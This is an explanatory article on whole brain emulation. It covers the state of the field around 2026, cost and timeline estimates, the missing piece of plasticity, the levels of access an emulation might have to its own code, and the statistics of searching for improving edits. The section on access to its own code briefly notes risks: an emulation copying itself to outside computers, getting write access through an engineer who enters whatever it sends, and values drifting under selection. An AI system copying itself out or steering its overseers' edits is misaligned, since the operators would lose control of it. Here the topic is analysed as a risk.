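# Brain emulations that can edit their own code and think faster than people: capabilities and risks

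## What a brain emulation is, and how far the work has got

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human being, and no model of any animal yet has all the parts that researchers think an emulation needs. Researchers in neuroscience, economics and philosophy have still written about the idea for decades, because a person in the form of software would differ from other people in important ways. Two of the differences bear on safety. Such a program might get permission to read and change its own code, and on fast enough hardware it might do far more thinking in a day than its operators, the people or organisation that run it.

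The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that distinguishes emulation from simulation. It describes a brain by a rule, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, which gives the brain's next state from its input $I$ and its state $x(t)$ at time $t$. A second system with rule $F$ simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, up to a relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise,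 so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

By this definition, a chatbot that has learned to write like someone is not an emulation of that person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either have the memory trace or report that it had none.

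General-purpose AI systems are even less like brain emulations, since they don't copy any particular brain. Their "neural networks" are loosely inspired by biology, but their designers don't try to match any brain's wiring. In a 2026 essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, compares these systems to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles.

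### How one would make an emulation

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where a pulse in one cell raises or lowers the chance that the next cell will send a pulse of its own. A connectome is a map of the neurons and their connections. A brain learns and remembers through plasticity, which means changes in its connections and cells. Synapses strengthen and weaken, new ones grow, and old ones disappear.

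The procedure that Zanichelli and colleagues describe begins with a living animal. Researchers record its neurons' activity with electrodes, or with microscopes that watch cells light up when active. After the animal dies, they fix its brain in place with chemicals, cut it by machine into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with a microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is the connectome. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses and adjust the parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings. The last step is to give the model a simulated or robotic body, because without one it has nothing to sense or move. Because the scan destroys the tissue, nobody could survive it with present methods.

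Sandberg and Bostrom's boldest claim is that emulating a brain requires rather little understanding of how brains think. The model needs a list of the brain's parts, their states, and the local rules by which they affect one another, and intelligence should then emerge from it as it does from the brain. The claim assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail between atoms and whole brain regions, a model can leave out everything finer without changing behaviour. Computers have this property, since one can copy what a chip computes without tracking its electric currents, but whether brains have it is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom laid out eleven levels of detail, and an informal poll at their 2007 workshop favoured the fourth to sixth, roughly from networks of pulsing neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside them. They accept that whole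 brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack scale separation. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail among the field's central unsolved questions.

The roadmap also ranked levels of success. The lowest are a parts list and a complete scan. The next is a model that shows basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, followed by a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn but doesn't reproduce a particular person. An individual emulation ranks above that and keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly left aside the further questions of whether it would be conscious and the same person.

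### What follows from being software

Because the state of a running program is data, operators could pause an emulation, store a copy of it at one moment (a saved state), and later restart from that copy as many times and on as many machines as they could afford. They could also move the emulation to other hardware over an ordinary communication line.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what this would mean for labour. He began from the premise that writing an intelligent program from scratch might prove extremely hard, in which case computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone could program them with human-level intelligence. If neuroscientists could by then model small brain units well enough, they could port a whole mind to a computer without understanding it, as programmers port old software to a new machine. Even with crude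 eyes and fingers, such uploads could write novels or do mathematics, so investors would pay to create them.

Hanson's most dramatic prediction concerned copying. An upload trained as a contract lawyer could keep agreeing to be copied as long as each copy could expect to earn enough to find life worth living, so wages in that trade would fall towards the least that any such lawyer would accept. Hanson also foresaw uploads that ran at many times human speed, backups that came close to immortality, and pirates who forced stolen copies to work. These predictions all rest on argument. The ability to save and copy an emulation would follow almost automatically from running it on an ordinary digital computer, but the economic predictions also assume that AI remains hard to build.

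### What exists in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed five species. The table gives their findings, updated with fly and fish work reported in 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete connectomes | crawling and simple responses in a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | mostly single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
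| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, both sexes | whole brain, a few behaviours |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | human-sized networks with guessed wiring |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. By the report's estimate, the first worm connectome, in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are more expensive to map because they are bigger and more tangled. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. For a whole human connectome to cost a billion dollars, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent.

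Emulation needs more than money for maps. The short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The best evidence for this is the worm, which still has no good emulation although its wiring has been public for forty years. By Schons's estimate, a single chip of the 1980s could have run 2,000 simple model neurons, several times what the worm has. But nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, and then only for minutes. The wiring is also an incomplete guide to how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers switched on worm neurons with light and tracked the effect across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because some chemical messages bypass the synapses.

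Simulating more neurons does not make up for missing data. In 2024 a group at Fudan University ran a network of 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, but much more slowly than a living brain runs. As Schons explains, the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan much too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. The project tested whether computers could run a network of that size, and did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

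The most vivid demonstration so far is a virtual fly, which the company Eon Systems showed in a video in March 2026. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to brush dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome. Each neuron is a very simple unit that adds up incoming pulses, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its charge passes a threshold. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the connectome. A few "descending" neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, then set turning, speed, grooming and feeding. The body, which has 87 joints, moves accordingly, and this changes what the fly senses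 next.

Less of the fly's behaviour comes from the copied brain than the video suggests. The copied wiring links a taste or a touch to a command, but the leg movements come from separate controllers that had learned to imitate walking flies, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body. They used a handful of descending neurons, where the insect has more than a thousand. The simulated visual system runs, but the engineers call its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this is a rough attempt at emulating some circuits, with a simulation of walking attached. Eon Systems warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour. The field is small enough that its critics and builders overlap. Philip Shiu, whose brain model the company used, worked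 on the demonstration, co-wrote the 2025 report and holds equity in Eon, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) disclose on the report's website.

The virtual fly lacked a nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, but a map that includes one now exists. A consortium unveiled the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system in October 2025 (HHMI Janelia, *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*, 2025) and published it in *Cell* in September 2026. The map, the largest connectome of a whole brain so far, covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026) and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026).

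The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would take some 23 million working years. Schons reports that Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would still leave around 280,000 years of work if human neurons were as easy to trace as a fly's. Human neurons are harder to trace, since even a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours.

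The comparison with female flies also gives a hint of how exact a copy may have to be. Just under five percent of the neurons in the male's brain are found only in males or differ in form between the sexes, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology attributes marked differences in behaviour to such small changes. A model with 95 percent of its neurons right could presumably still behave very differently from the animal it copies.

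### Plasticity, the missing part

Eon's engineers describe plasticity and learning as "largely missing" from their fly. No existing model has all four of the things that Schons says any viable emulation must include: the wiring; certain non-neuronal cells and chemical systems such as hormones; accurate neural activity; and plasticity.

To see why a model without plasticity cannot form memories, split the brain's state in two. Let $x$ be the activity of the neurons at a given moment and $W$ the strengths of all the connections. Activity changes within milliseconds, according to a rule that depends on $W$:

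$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), W(t))$$

In a living brain the connections change too, more slowly, under the influence of activity and of chemical signals $m$:

$$W(t+1) = h(W(t), x(t), m(t))$$

A model without plasticity replaces the second line with $W(t+1) = W(t)$. Suppose someone tells it a name. The sound sets off a pattern of activity, and the model may be able to use the name while that pattern lasts. Nothing else in the model changes, so once the pattern fades, no trace of the name is left. The model could still have the memories that were in $W$ at the time of the scan, but it could not form new lasting ones.

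Present methods are also least suited to discovering the second rule. A connectome comes from dead tissue and captures $W$ at a single moment, and many different learning rules could have produced the same $W$. Recordings from living brains last minutes or hours, while some memories take days to settle. A Columbia-led team has made some progress on one specialised circuit in one electric fish, by combining the wiring of part of the hindbrain with other evidence about how the circuit learns to predict sensations. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date.

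Definitions of a brain emulation differ on whether it must be able to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic level requires full learning capacity. The minimum requirements listed on the 2025 report's website cover neurons, wiring, cell types and timing, but not plasticity. Someone could therefore in good faith announce a "minimal brain emulation" of a fly, or eventually of a person, that never learns anything.

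A frozen emulation, which cannot form lasting memories, would be useful to neuroscience and would pose few of the dangers that people associate with uploads. An emulation that studies its own code has to remember what it learned days earlier, and one that follows a plan over years of subjective time (thinking measured by how long a biological brain would need for it) has to build up knowledge over those years. Running a frozen emulation a thousand times faster would only produce the same short stretches of thought more quickly. It might keep notes in a file, but it could use only as much of them as it could hold in mind at once, and it would never get better at anything through practice.

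Slightly wrong learning rules might be worse than none, since experience would then change the emulation in ways it would not have changed the original person. Hanson expected that copies that were almost good enough, but got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide. Any argument about an emulation that learns and plans therefore assumes full and accurate plasticity, which nobody has yet achieved even in an emulation of a worm.

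### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons forecasts that a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish could come within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These estimates are very uncertain. Costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human twenty to fifty more. The forecast also assumes that prices keep falling steeply, because Schons's simple extrapolation from present costs gives about a hundred billion dollars for the first human connectome alone. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, also put human emulation "a few decades away", but its estimate is hardly independent, since its investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report.

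These dates are for emulating a generic human brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals, so Schons expects that the first emulations won't preserve anyone's personality. Schons regards transferring a particular person, which most arguments about uploads take for granted, as a further and more speculative step.

Highly capable AI seems very likely to arrive before brain emulation. Hanson's scenario depended on AI being the harder problem, but AI has so far proved easier. Systems that don't copy a brain already write prose and do mathematics, which Hanson thought early uploads could do to earn a living. AI should speed up parts of the work on emulation, as it already has for tracing neurons. Schons doubts that it will shorten the overall process by much, because so many of the steps involve handling tissue, at a pace set by chemistry and physics, and have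 to happen in sequence. Even a very capable AI would have to wait for a mouse brain to be chemically treated and imaged under a microscope, and then for someone to find out whether the scan had captured the right things.

AI also weakens the motive to fund emulations. Hanson expected investors to fund uploads for the work the uploads would do. If other software does that work at lower cost, the tens of billions will have to come from people who want an emulation for some other reason. Schons and the Allen Institute mostly point to medicine and basic neuroscience, and a generic brain would be enough for much of that.

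## What access to its own code would let an emulation do

If someone funds a human emulation with the full plasticity that every present model lacks, its operators must decide how much of its own program it may read or change. "Access to its own code" can mean several things, ranging from permission to look at its brain data to permission to rewrite it. Nobody can test these kinds of access on a human emulation yet, so claims about them rest on argument or calculation, apart from some measurements from medicine.

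The program would have two parts. One is the simulator, the code that people wrote to apply the rules for neurons and synapses. The other is the brain data, which record one particular brain: its activity $x$ and its connection strengths $W$. The two rules given earlier also depend on settings that the whole program shares, such as how strongly each type of receptor responds. With $\theta$ for those settings, the rules become

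$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), W(t); \theta)$$

$$W(t+1) = h(W(t), x(t), m(t); \theta)$$

### Five levels of access

The most limited form of access is read-only. The emulation can look up any value of $x$, $W$ or $\theta$, as a programmer inspects a running program, but can't change any of them. It might see from its own activity that it was tiring before it felt tired, or check whether a week's practice had strengthened any connections. One risk is that an emulation that can read all of its data and also send files to an outside computer could copy itself.

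An emulation that controls its global parameters, $\theta$, can change them to simulate a drug. Halving one number, for example, is roughly equivalent to giving a living brain a medicine that blocks half its receptors of one type. The change takes effect at once, puts no strain on organs such as the liver, and ends as soon as the emulation restores the old value. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests mimicking drugs in this way, along with neurosurgery and genetic changes.

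Medicine gives some reason to expect large effects from small changes of this kind. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) notes that a common class of antidepressants alters emotional processing, that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. By contrast, patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder concludes that the rule by which a brain changes is much more sensitive than the rule by which it runs from moment to moment. That argument is about how accurate an emulation has to be, but it applies equally to deliberate edits.

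An emulation with finer access could edit particular cells or connections by overwriting chosen entries in $W$. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so changing one would almost certainly have no noticeable effect. A useful edit would have to change a great many together, and the emulation would need some way of knowing which ones.

Adding or replacing parts goes further, because it changes what the brain is made of. The emulation might give itself more neurons in some region, or swap a circuit for an ordinary program that does the same job. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, imagines new senses, including one for perceiving the structure of computer code. The old brain would have to learn to use the new part, as it would an implant, so this level also depends on simulating plasticity accurately.

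Finally, an emulation might write a successor, a new program that need not contain any of its brain data. Chalmers's *The Singularity* starts from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. An emulation could try to do the same without surpassing people. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that if human researchers can design a general AI, simulated humans can design one faster.

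People often count writing a successor as self-improvement, but an emulation could do it without access to its own code. It would need only a computer on which it can write programs, so locking all the brain data would not prevent it. How much that matters depends on what other AI exists by then. djbinder doubts that emulations would be a competitive starting point for building superintelligence, since purpose-built AI would do the same thinking at a tiny fraction of the cost.

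### Learning, tools and copies

The two equations make it fairly easy to distinguish self-modification from learning, tool use and copying. Self-modification is a change that the emulation makes to $x$, $W$ or $\theta$ by some route other than $f$ and $h$, or a change it makes to the rules themselves. Learning is any change in $W$ that $h$ produces. An emulation that practises the violin ends up with different connections, as a violinist does, but it has followed its rules without overwriting anything. Using a tool changes only the input $I$, and copying duplicates the whole program without altering it.

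Some cases are near the boundary between using a tool and adding a part. A calculator is a tool if the emulation reads its display through simulated eyes, but it becomes a part if the emulation wires its output directly into simulated neurons that used to get their signals from other neurons. A rough test is whether removing the device would leave the same program as before, apart from what the emulation learned in the meantime.

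A virtual cup of coffee is harder to classify. It feels like an ordinary drink, but the simulated body has only the chemistry that programmers wrote into it, so drinking the coffee amounts to setting a global parameter, $\theta$, for a few hours. An emulation that could make any virtual drink it liked would therefore have that level of access, regardless of its formal permissions.

Saved states let operators get some of the benefits of editing without editing anything. Shulman points out that people's productivity varies widely with fatigue, distraction and boredom. Operators could save an emulation at its most productive, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also teach the same subject to thousands of copies by different methods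 and keep the copy that learned it best. Every change in these copies comes from $h$, so by the definition above they have only learned. A ban on editing would therefore not stop operators from producing a much better worker in this way.

The hardest case to classify is an emulation that asks an operator to make the edit. Suppose it sends an engineer 40,000 new connection strengths to enter. Access means permission plus the means to use it, so an engineer who enters whatever arrives gives the emulation write access with a short delay, even though the engineer is literally the one making the change. If the engineer can work out what the new values will do, and sometimes refuses to enter them, the operators control the edits. Whether the emulation has write access therefore depends less on who enters the values than on whether anyone can tell what an edit would do by reading it.

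### Why reading the code is not the same as understanding it

Nobody could understand most of an emulation's program by reading it. The exception is the simulator, which would be ordinary software with comments and documentation. An emulation that had been a good programmer could learn how the simulator works, but that would teach it only how neurons in general behave. Its own memories, skills and habits would be in the brain data, which nobody wrote or documented.

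djbinder estimates that each synapse takes about 100 bits to describe: which cells it joins, where on the cell it sits, its type and its strength. For 170 trillion synapses this comes to roughly two petabytes. An emulation that inspected one synapse per second without a break would need about 5.4 million years of subjective time to get through them all. Even at a thousand times human speed, that is 5,400 years on the operators' clocks.

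An emulation would have trouble understanding its own table of connections mainly because no entry is labeled as part of, say, its knowledge of French or its fear of dogs, and the same connection may well contribute to both. The table's size is a smaller problem, since software could read it. Researchers mapped the wiring of the worm C. elegans decades ago and still have no good emulation of it, which shows how little a wiring diagram explains by itself.

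Programmers manage large programs by dividing them into modules, each with a defined job. A sorting routine, for example, takes a list and returns it in order. Any other routine that does this can replace it, and a programmer can sometimes prove that the two give the same results. A patch of cortex comes with no definition of its job, so a programmer has no standard for proving that a replacement is correct. Salamon says that the brain looks "a whole lot like spaghetti code", meaning code whose parts depend on one another in tangled ways.

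According to Sotala, a mind must understand its own architecture to know which changes to itself are sensible. An AI designed to be modified could read its own design documents, and if it came across a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it used, it could simply replace the old one. Sotala expects uploads to have a harder time, especially if they arrive before neuroscientists fully understand the brain. That order is quite likely, given Sandberg and Bostrom's view that one can emulate a brain with little understanding of how it thinks.

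This contrast is somewhat weaker now, because companies did not go on to build the tidy, self-documenting AI imagined in 2012. Today's leading AI systems are mostly huge tables of learned numbers, and djbinder compares scanning a brain to obtaining the weights of an artificial neural network. These systems are also hard to understand by reading, although they have a regular layout and a known training procedure, which a brain lacks.

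Brains do have modules in some sense. Psychologists have proposed specialised ones for face recognition, language, number, fear and much else. But as Sotala notes, these modules are functions, and a function need not sit in any one part of the brain. An emulation could therefore be convinced that it has a module for detecting cheats and still not know which synapses to change.

The best reason to think this opacity would be temporary is that an emulation would be well suited to neuroscience experiments. Researchers could record every neuron and replay the same minute repeatedly, changing one thing each time. They would probably come to understand an emulation much faster than they have living brains. But the experiments would take an unknown length of time, and access to the file would not be enough without them.

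### Improving a brain without understanding it

Evolution improved brains without any understanding of how they work, and Salamon argues that "if evolution can try variations, so can we". In the process Shulman describes, experimenters start from one saved state of an emulation and make thousands or millions of copies, each with slightly different education or software. They test all the copies, use the best as the template for the next generation, delete the rest to free the hardware, and repeat.

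The operators could run the experiments, and so could the emulation itself if it had permission to edit, run and delete copies. It wouldn't have to risk its own mind, because the copies would suffer the failures. Shulman expects most altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill, so the method requires deleting copies and may seriously wrong them. The method also selects for whatever the tests measure, so a copy's values could drift without lowering its score. Salamon warns that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

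Brains tolerate a great deal of damage from injuries, which is often a reason for optimism about random edits because it suggests that many altered copies would survive. But the same tolerance means that most small edits would have little effect, and a search can't use an edit whose effect is too small to measure. Changes to global settings look like better candidates because they act everywhere at once. However, there are far fewer global settings than connections, so a search would run out of them much sooner.

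The two kinds of edit also differ in who could use them. djbinder thinks that most differences between people are in the wiring and few are in the rules. If so, a better setting of $\theta$ found in one emulation might well suit others, while a change to particular connections would probably fit only copies of the same person. Shulman thinks that the more the improvements depend on the quirks of one brain, the greater the economic advantage of a large group of copies of that brain, because they can pool the results of their experiments.

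### How long a search might take

Nobody knows how often a random edit would improve an emulation, but working through a calculation with invented numbers shows which quantities matter.

This example assumes that one edit in 2,000 raises ability by 1 percent and that the others are useless or harmful. Ability is measured by a test score, such as the number of programming problems solved. Each test lasts 30 subjective days, which is three days of wall-clock time at a speed-up factor $s$ of 10. The experimenters must try 2,000 edits on average to find a good one. If they run 1,000 copies at once, that takes two batches, or six days.

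Gains of 1 percent multiply, so doubling ability takes $\ln 2 / \ln 1.01$ of them, which is about 70. For a search with gain $g$ per useful edit, a fraction $p$ of useful edits, test length $L$ and $N$ copies at a time, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)} \times \frac{L}{p\,N\,s} \approx 70 \times \frac{30 \text{ days}}{\frac{1}{2000} \times 1000 \times 10} = 420 \text{ days}$$

The search uses 140,000 altered copies. It assumes that useful edits stay equally common as the experimenters find more of them, and that two useful edits found in the same batch can be combined. If the experimenters could keep only one useful edit per batch, the doubling time would rise to about 530 days.

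The calculation that a human mind's ability could double in fourteen months depends on the large, unstated assumption that one test is enough to reveal a gain of 1 percent. Doubling it that quickly, by a process that requires no insight, would be alarming.

Suppose an emulation's score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 percent. If the experimenters test 1,000 copies whose edits do nothing, the luckiest copy will typically score about 16 percent above average. A copy with a real gain of 1 percent would have only about one chance in 500 of getting the top score in such a batch. Experimenters who kept the best scorer of each three-day batch would be selecting for luck, and after 420 days they would have 140 edits, hardly any of which helped.

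The remedy is to test each edit many times. To compare an edited version with the original, the standard formula for the number of runs in each arm of the experiment is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 5^2}{1^2} \approx 390$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the gain to be detected, both in percent. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

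All the edits can share one group of unedited copies, so that group adds almost nothing to the total number of runs. But each of the 2,000 edits now needs 390 runs of its own. Finding a single gain takes 780,000 runs, or over six years. Doubling takes about 55 million runs, or 450 years. Even then, the experimenters would miss a fifth of the real gains, and 2.5 percent of useless edits would pass as improvements by chance. If nearly all the edits were useless rather than harmful, there would be about fifty false winners for each real one. Retesting the winners would eliminate most of the false ones and add only a few percent more runs.

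### Making the tests more sensitive

Emulations allow much better experiments than people do. To test an edit, experimenters can make copies from one saved state, edit some of them, and give them all the same problems in the same order. The copies don't differ in age, health, education or mood, as the volunteers who take the drug and those who take the placebo do in a drug trial. Much of the noise then affects the edited and unedited copies alike, and cancels out when the experimenters subtract one score from the other.

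If the two scores have correlation $\rho$, the number of runs falls from 390 to $390(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.9, each edit needs 39 runs, and the doubling time falls from 450 years to 45. Experimenters would want to repeat the comparison from several saved states, because an edit that helps someone who is rested and cheerful may not help when they are tired or unhappy.

How high the correlation could be is an open question, because an edit is a small difference between two brains, and chaos can make that difference grow. Two copies might think almost the same thoughts for the first minute of a test, but after a month one might by chance have found a clever approach that the other never considered. Starting from the same saved state should therefore help a lot with tests of reaction time or short-term memory, but less with tests of month-long projects, which are closer to what anyone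 would want to improve.

Experimenters could save more time by discarding failed edits early. If most edits impair the copy, as Shulman expects, many of the failures should be obvious within a few subjective hours. If nine in ten edits are discarded this way in negligible time, then with the correlation of 0.9, the doubling time falls to about four and a half years.

| Assumptions (all illustrative) | Runs per 1% gain | Time per gain | Time to double ability |
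|---|---|---|---|
| One run reveals a gain | 2,000 | 6 days | 420 days |
| 390 runs per edit | 780,000 | 6.4 years | 450 years |
| Shared saved states, correlation 0.9 | 78,000 | 234 days | 45 years |
| The same, with 90% of edits discarded early | 7,800 | 23 days | 4.5 years |

The figures in the table vary by a factor of nearly 400 entirely because of how well the experimenters can measure, since every row assumes the same brain, edits and hardware. Any claim that such a search would be quick or hopeless therefore depends on an assumption about testing.

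Large gains are far easier to detect than small ones, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. An edit that raises scores by 5 percent needs only about 16 runs. If one in 2,000 edits did this, doubling would take under four years even without shared saved states or early discarding, but such edits are presumably rarer. Sensible experimenters would still look for large effects first, by changing global settings and whole classes of cells, though such blunt changes are likely to have the most side effects.

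Hardware is another constraint. djbinder estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips from the early 2020s), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times real time. If that is right, a speed-up of 10 is out of reach, and every time in the table doubles. Running 1,000 copies at once would take 10 to 40 million chips. Even the noiseless search in the top row would cost between $400 billion and $1.6 trillion, and the one in the bottom row about four times as much. A search on this scale makes sense only if emulations become hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run. That may happen, but the first emulation will not be able to run such a search when it is first switched on.

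### Harms that appear slowly

Testing an edit on more copies can't reveal harm that takes longer than the test to appear. A thousand copies tested for a subjective month accumulate 83 years of experience, which is plenty for detecting a random fault, such as a seizure that each copy has a small chance of suffering on any given day. But if the edit does harm only after a year, a one-month test would miss it regardless of the number of copies.

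Edits to the learning rule are especially likely to cause delayed harm. For example, an emulation whose synapses were edited to strengthen a little more readily might learn faster and pass every test in the first month. Over several years, however, new memories might overwrite old ones, or habits might become impossible to break. djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to remain coherent but to change much as a person does after long-term drug use, with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. It might even enter states that no biological brain can reach and that medical knowledge doesn't cover.

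Sotala acknowledges that some modifications could have unseen long-term problems, and proposes testing each copy intensively over an extended period. At $s = 10$, a test lasting ten subjective years would take one year by the clock. But the experimenters hope to find a gain every six days, and if they waited for this test after every gain, the seventy gains would take seventy years.

The experimenters would probably let the long tests run in the background and carry on with the search. In the fast 420-day version, by the time the first edit had finished its ten-year test, the template would contain about sixty further edits, each chosen because it worked in a brain that already had the first one. If every round restarted from the original saved state, nobody would have watched the current combination for longer than a subjective month. If the first edit turned out to be harmful, the experimenters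 could return to a saved state from a year earlier and lose everything since, or they could remove that one edit and test whether the other sixty still worked without it.

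## Upgrading perception, memory and reasoning

Anyone who searches for better edits by testing copies needs a score to compare them, so they must choose which ability to improve. Perception, memory and reasoning differ in which part of the brain would be changed and how much of the rest would have to adapt. Augmentation means any change that improves one of these abilities, whether the emulation or someone else makes it. Biologists have extended the senses of living animals with surprising ease and have had modest success with memory, but there is hardly any direct evidence about improving reasoning.

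### New senses

An emulation perceives whatever numbers its operators feed to its simulated sensory neurons (the input $I$ in the equations), so connecting a different camera is easy. An infrared camera that sends its picture to the simulated eyes as shades of grey is a tool, like night-vision goggles. A new sense needs an additional channel, such as a new type of receptor, or signals sent directly to a part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) that never received them before. The rest of the brain then has to use the new signals, either with its existing circuits or by learning through the rule $h$.

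Researchers once had good reason to doubt that an adult brain could do this. In classic experiments, kittens that grew up without the use of one eye never gained normal sight in it, and many researchers concluded that a brain must receive an input early in life to develop circuits for it.

The best evidence against that view comes from colour-blind monkeys. Male squirrel monkeys cannot tell red from green because they lack one of the three light-sensitive pigments that full colour vision requires. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues injected a virus carrying the human gene for the missing pigment under the retinas of two adults (*Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, 2009). They estimated that 15 to 36 percent of the targeted cone cells began to make the pigment. For more than a year before the injections, the monkeys had taken a test in which they touched a patch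 of coloured dots among grey ones to earn juice, and they had always failed with certain blue-greens and red-violets. About 20 weeks after the injections they began to pass with those colours, and they still passed more than two years later.

The treated monkeys seem to have gained a new colour sense, not just greater sensitivity to red light. If they had only become more sensitive to red, other hues would have become invisible to them, but they could still see the most likely of these when the researchers tested them. Their new sense was fairly coarse, since they needed colours at least two and a half times as saturated as a female born with full colour vision did.

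The improvement came just when the new pigment usually reaches high levels, so Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the brain did not have to rewire itself. It may have used its existing circuits for comparing blue with yellow. If so, the same upgrade would be one of the easiest edits to make to an emulation, because it would only require changing the sensitivity curve of a quarter of the simulated cones. *Dyschromatopsia*, a 2024 review, reports no effective treatment for red-green colour blindness in people, but software would avoid the problem of getting a virus safely into the eye.

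One extra dimension of colour is a small addition, though, and squirrel monkeys' brains may be unusually ready for it because some females of the species have it naturally. Infrared light is a harder test. Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, fitted adult rats with four infrared detectors around the head. Each detector controlled electrical pulses to its own spot in the cortex, and the pulses came faster as the light grew stronger. The rats had to learn to find which of four water spouts had an infrared lamp switched on, so guessing would have succeeded a quarter of the time. Fifteen rats with electrodes in the brain's touch area took an average of 3.8 days to reach 85 percent correct, and six with electrodes in the visual area took an average of 1.3 days.

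The visual area's advantage seems to have come from practice. All these rats had first learned the task with visible lamps, so the faster group received the new signals in an area they had already used for it. Rats without that training took 4.0 days with electrodes in the visual area and 4.3 days with electrodes in the touch area, although with only three rats in each group, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The layout of the signals probably matters more, since rats in an earlier experiment with a single detector needed 22 days on average. Engineers giving an emulation a new sense would likewise need to find a signal format that its brain could learn quickly.

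The new sense did not displace the old ones. In a harder task, rats had to choose the spout where both a visible and an infrared lamp were on, and ignore spouts with only one on. The first three rats struggled, apparently because the device overstimulated them in a small chamber. With a larger chamber and less sensitive detectors, three more rats learned the task in about four sessions, and after some tuning they averaged 93.5 percent correct in their best five sessions. In another experiment, rats with electrodes in the touch area of the brain could still judge the width of a gap with their whiskers, and some got better at it.

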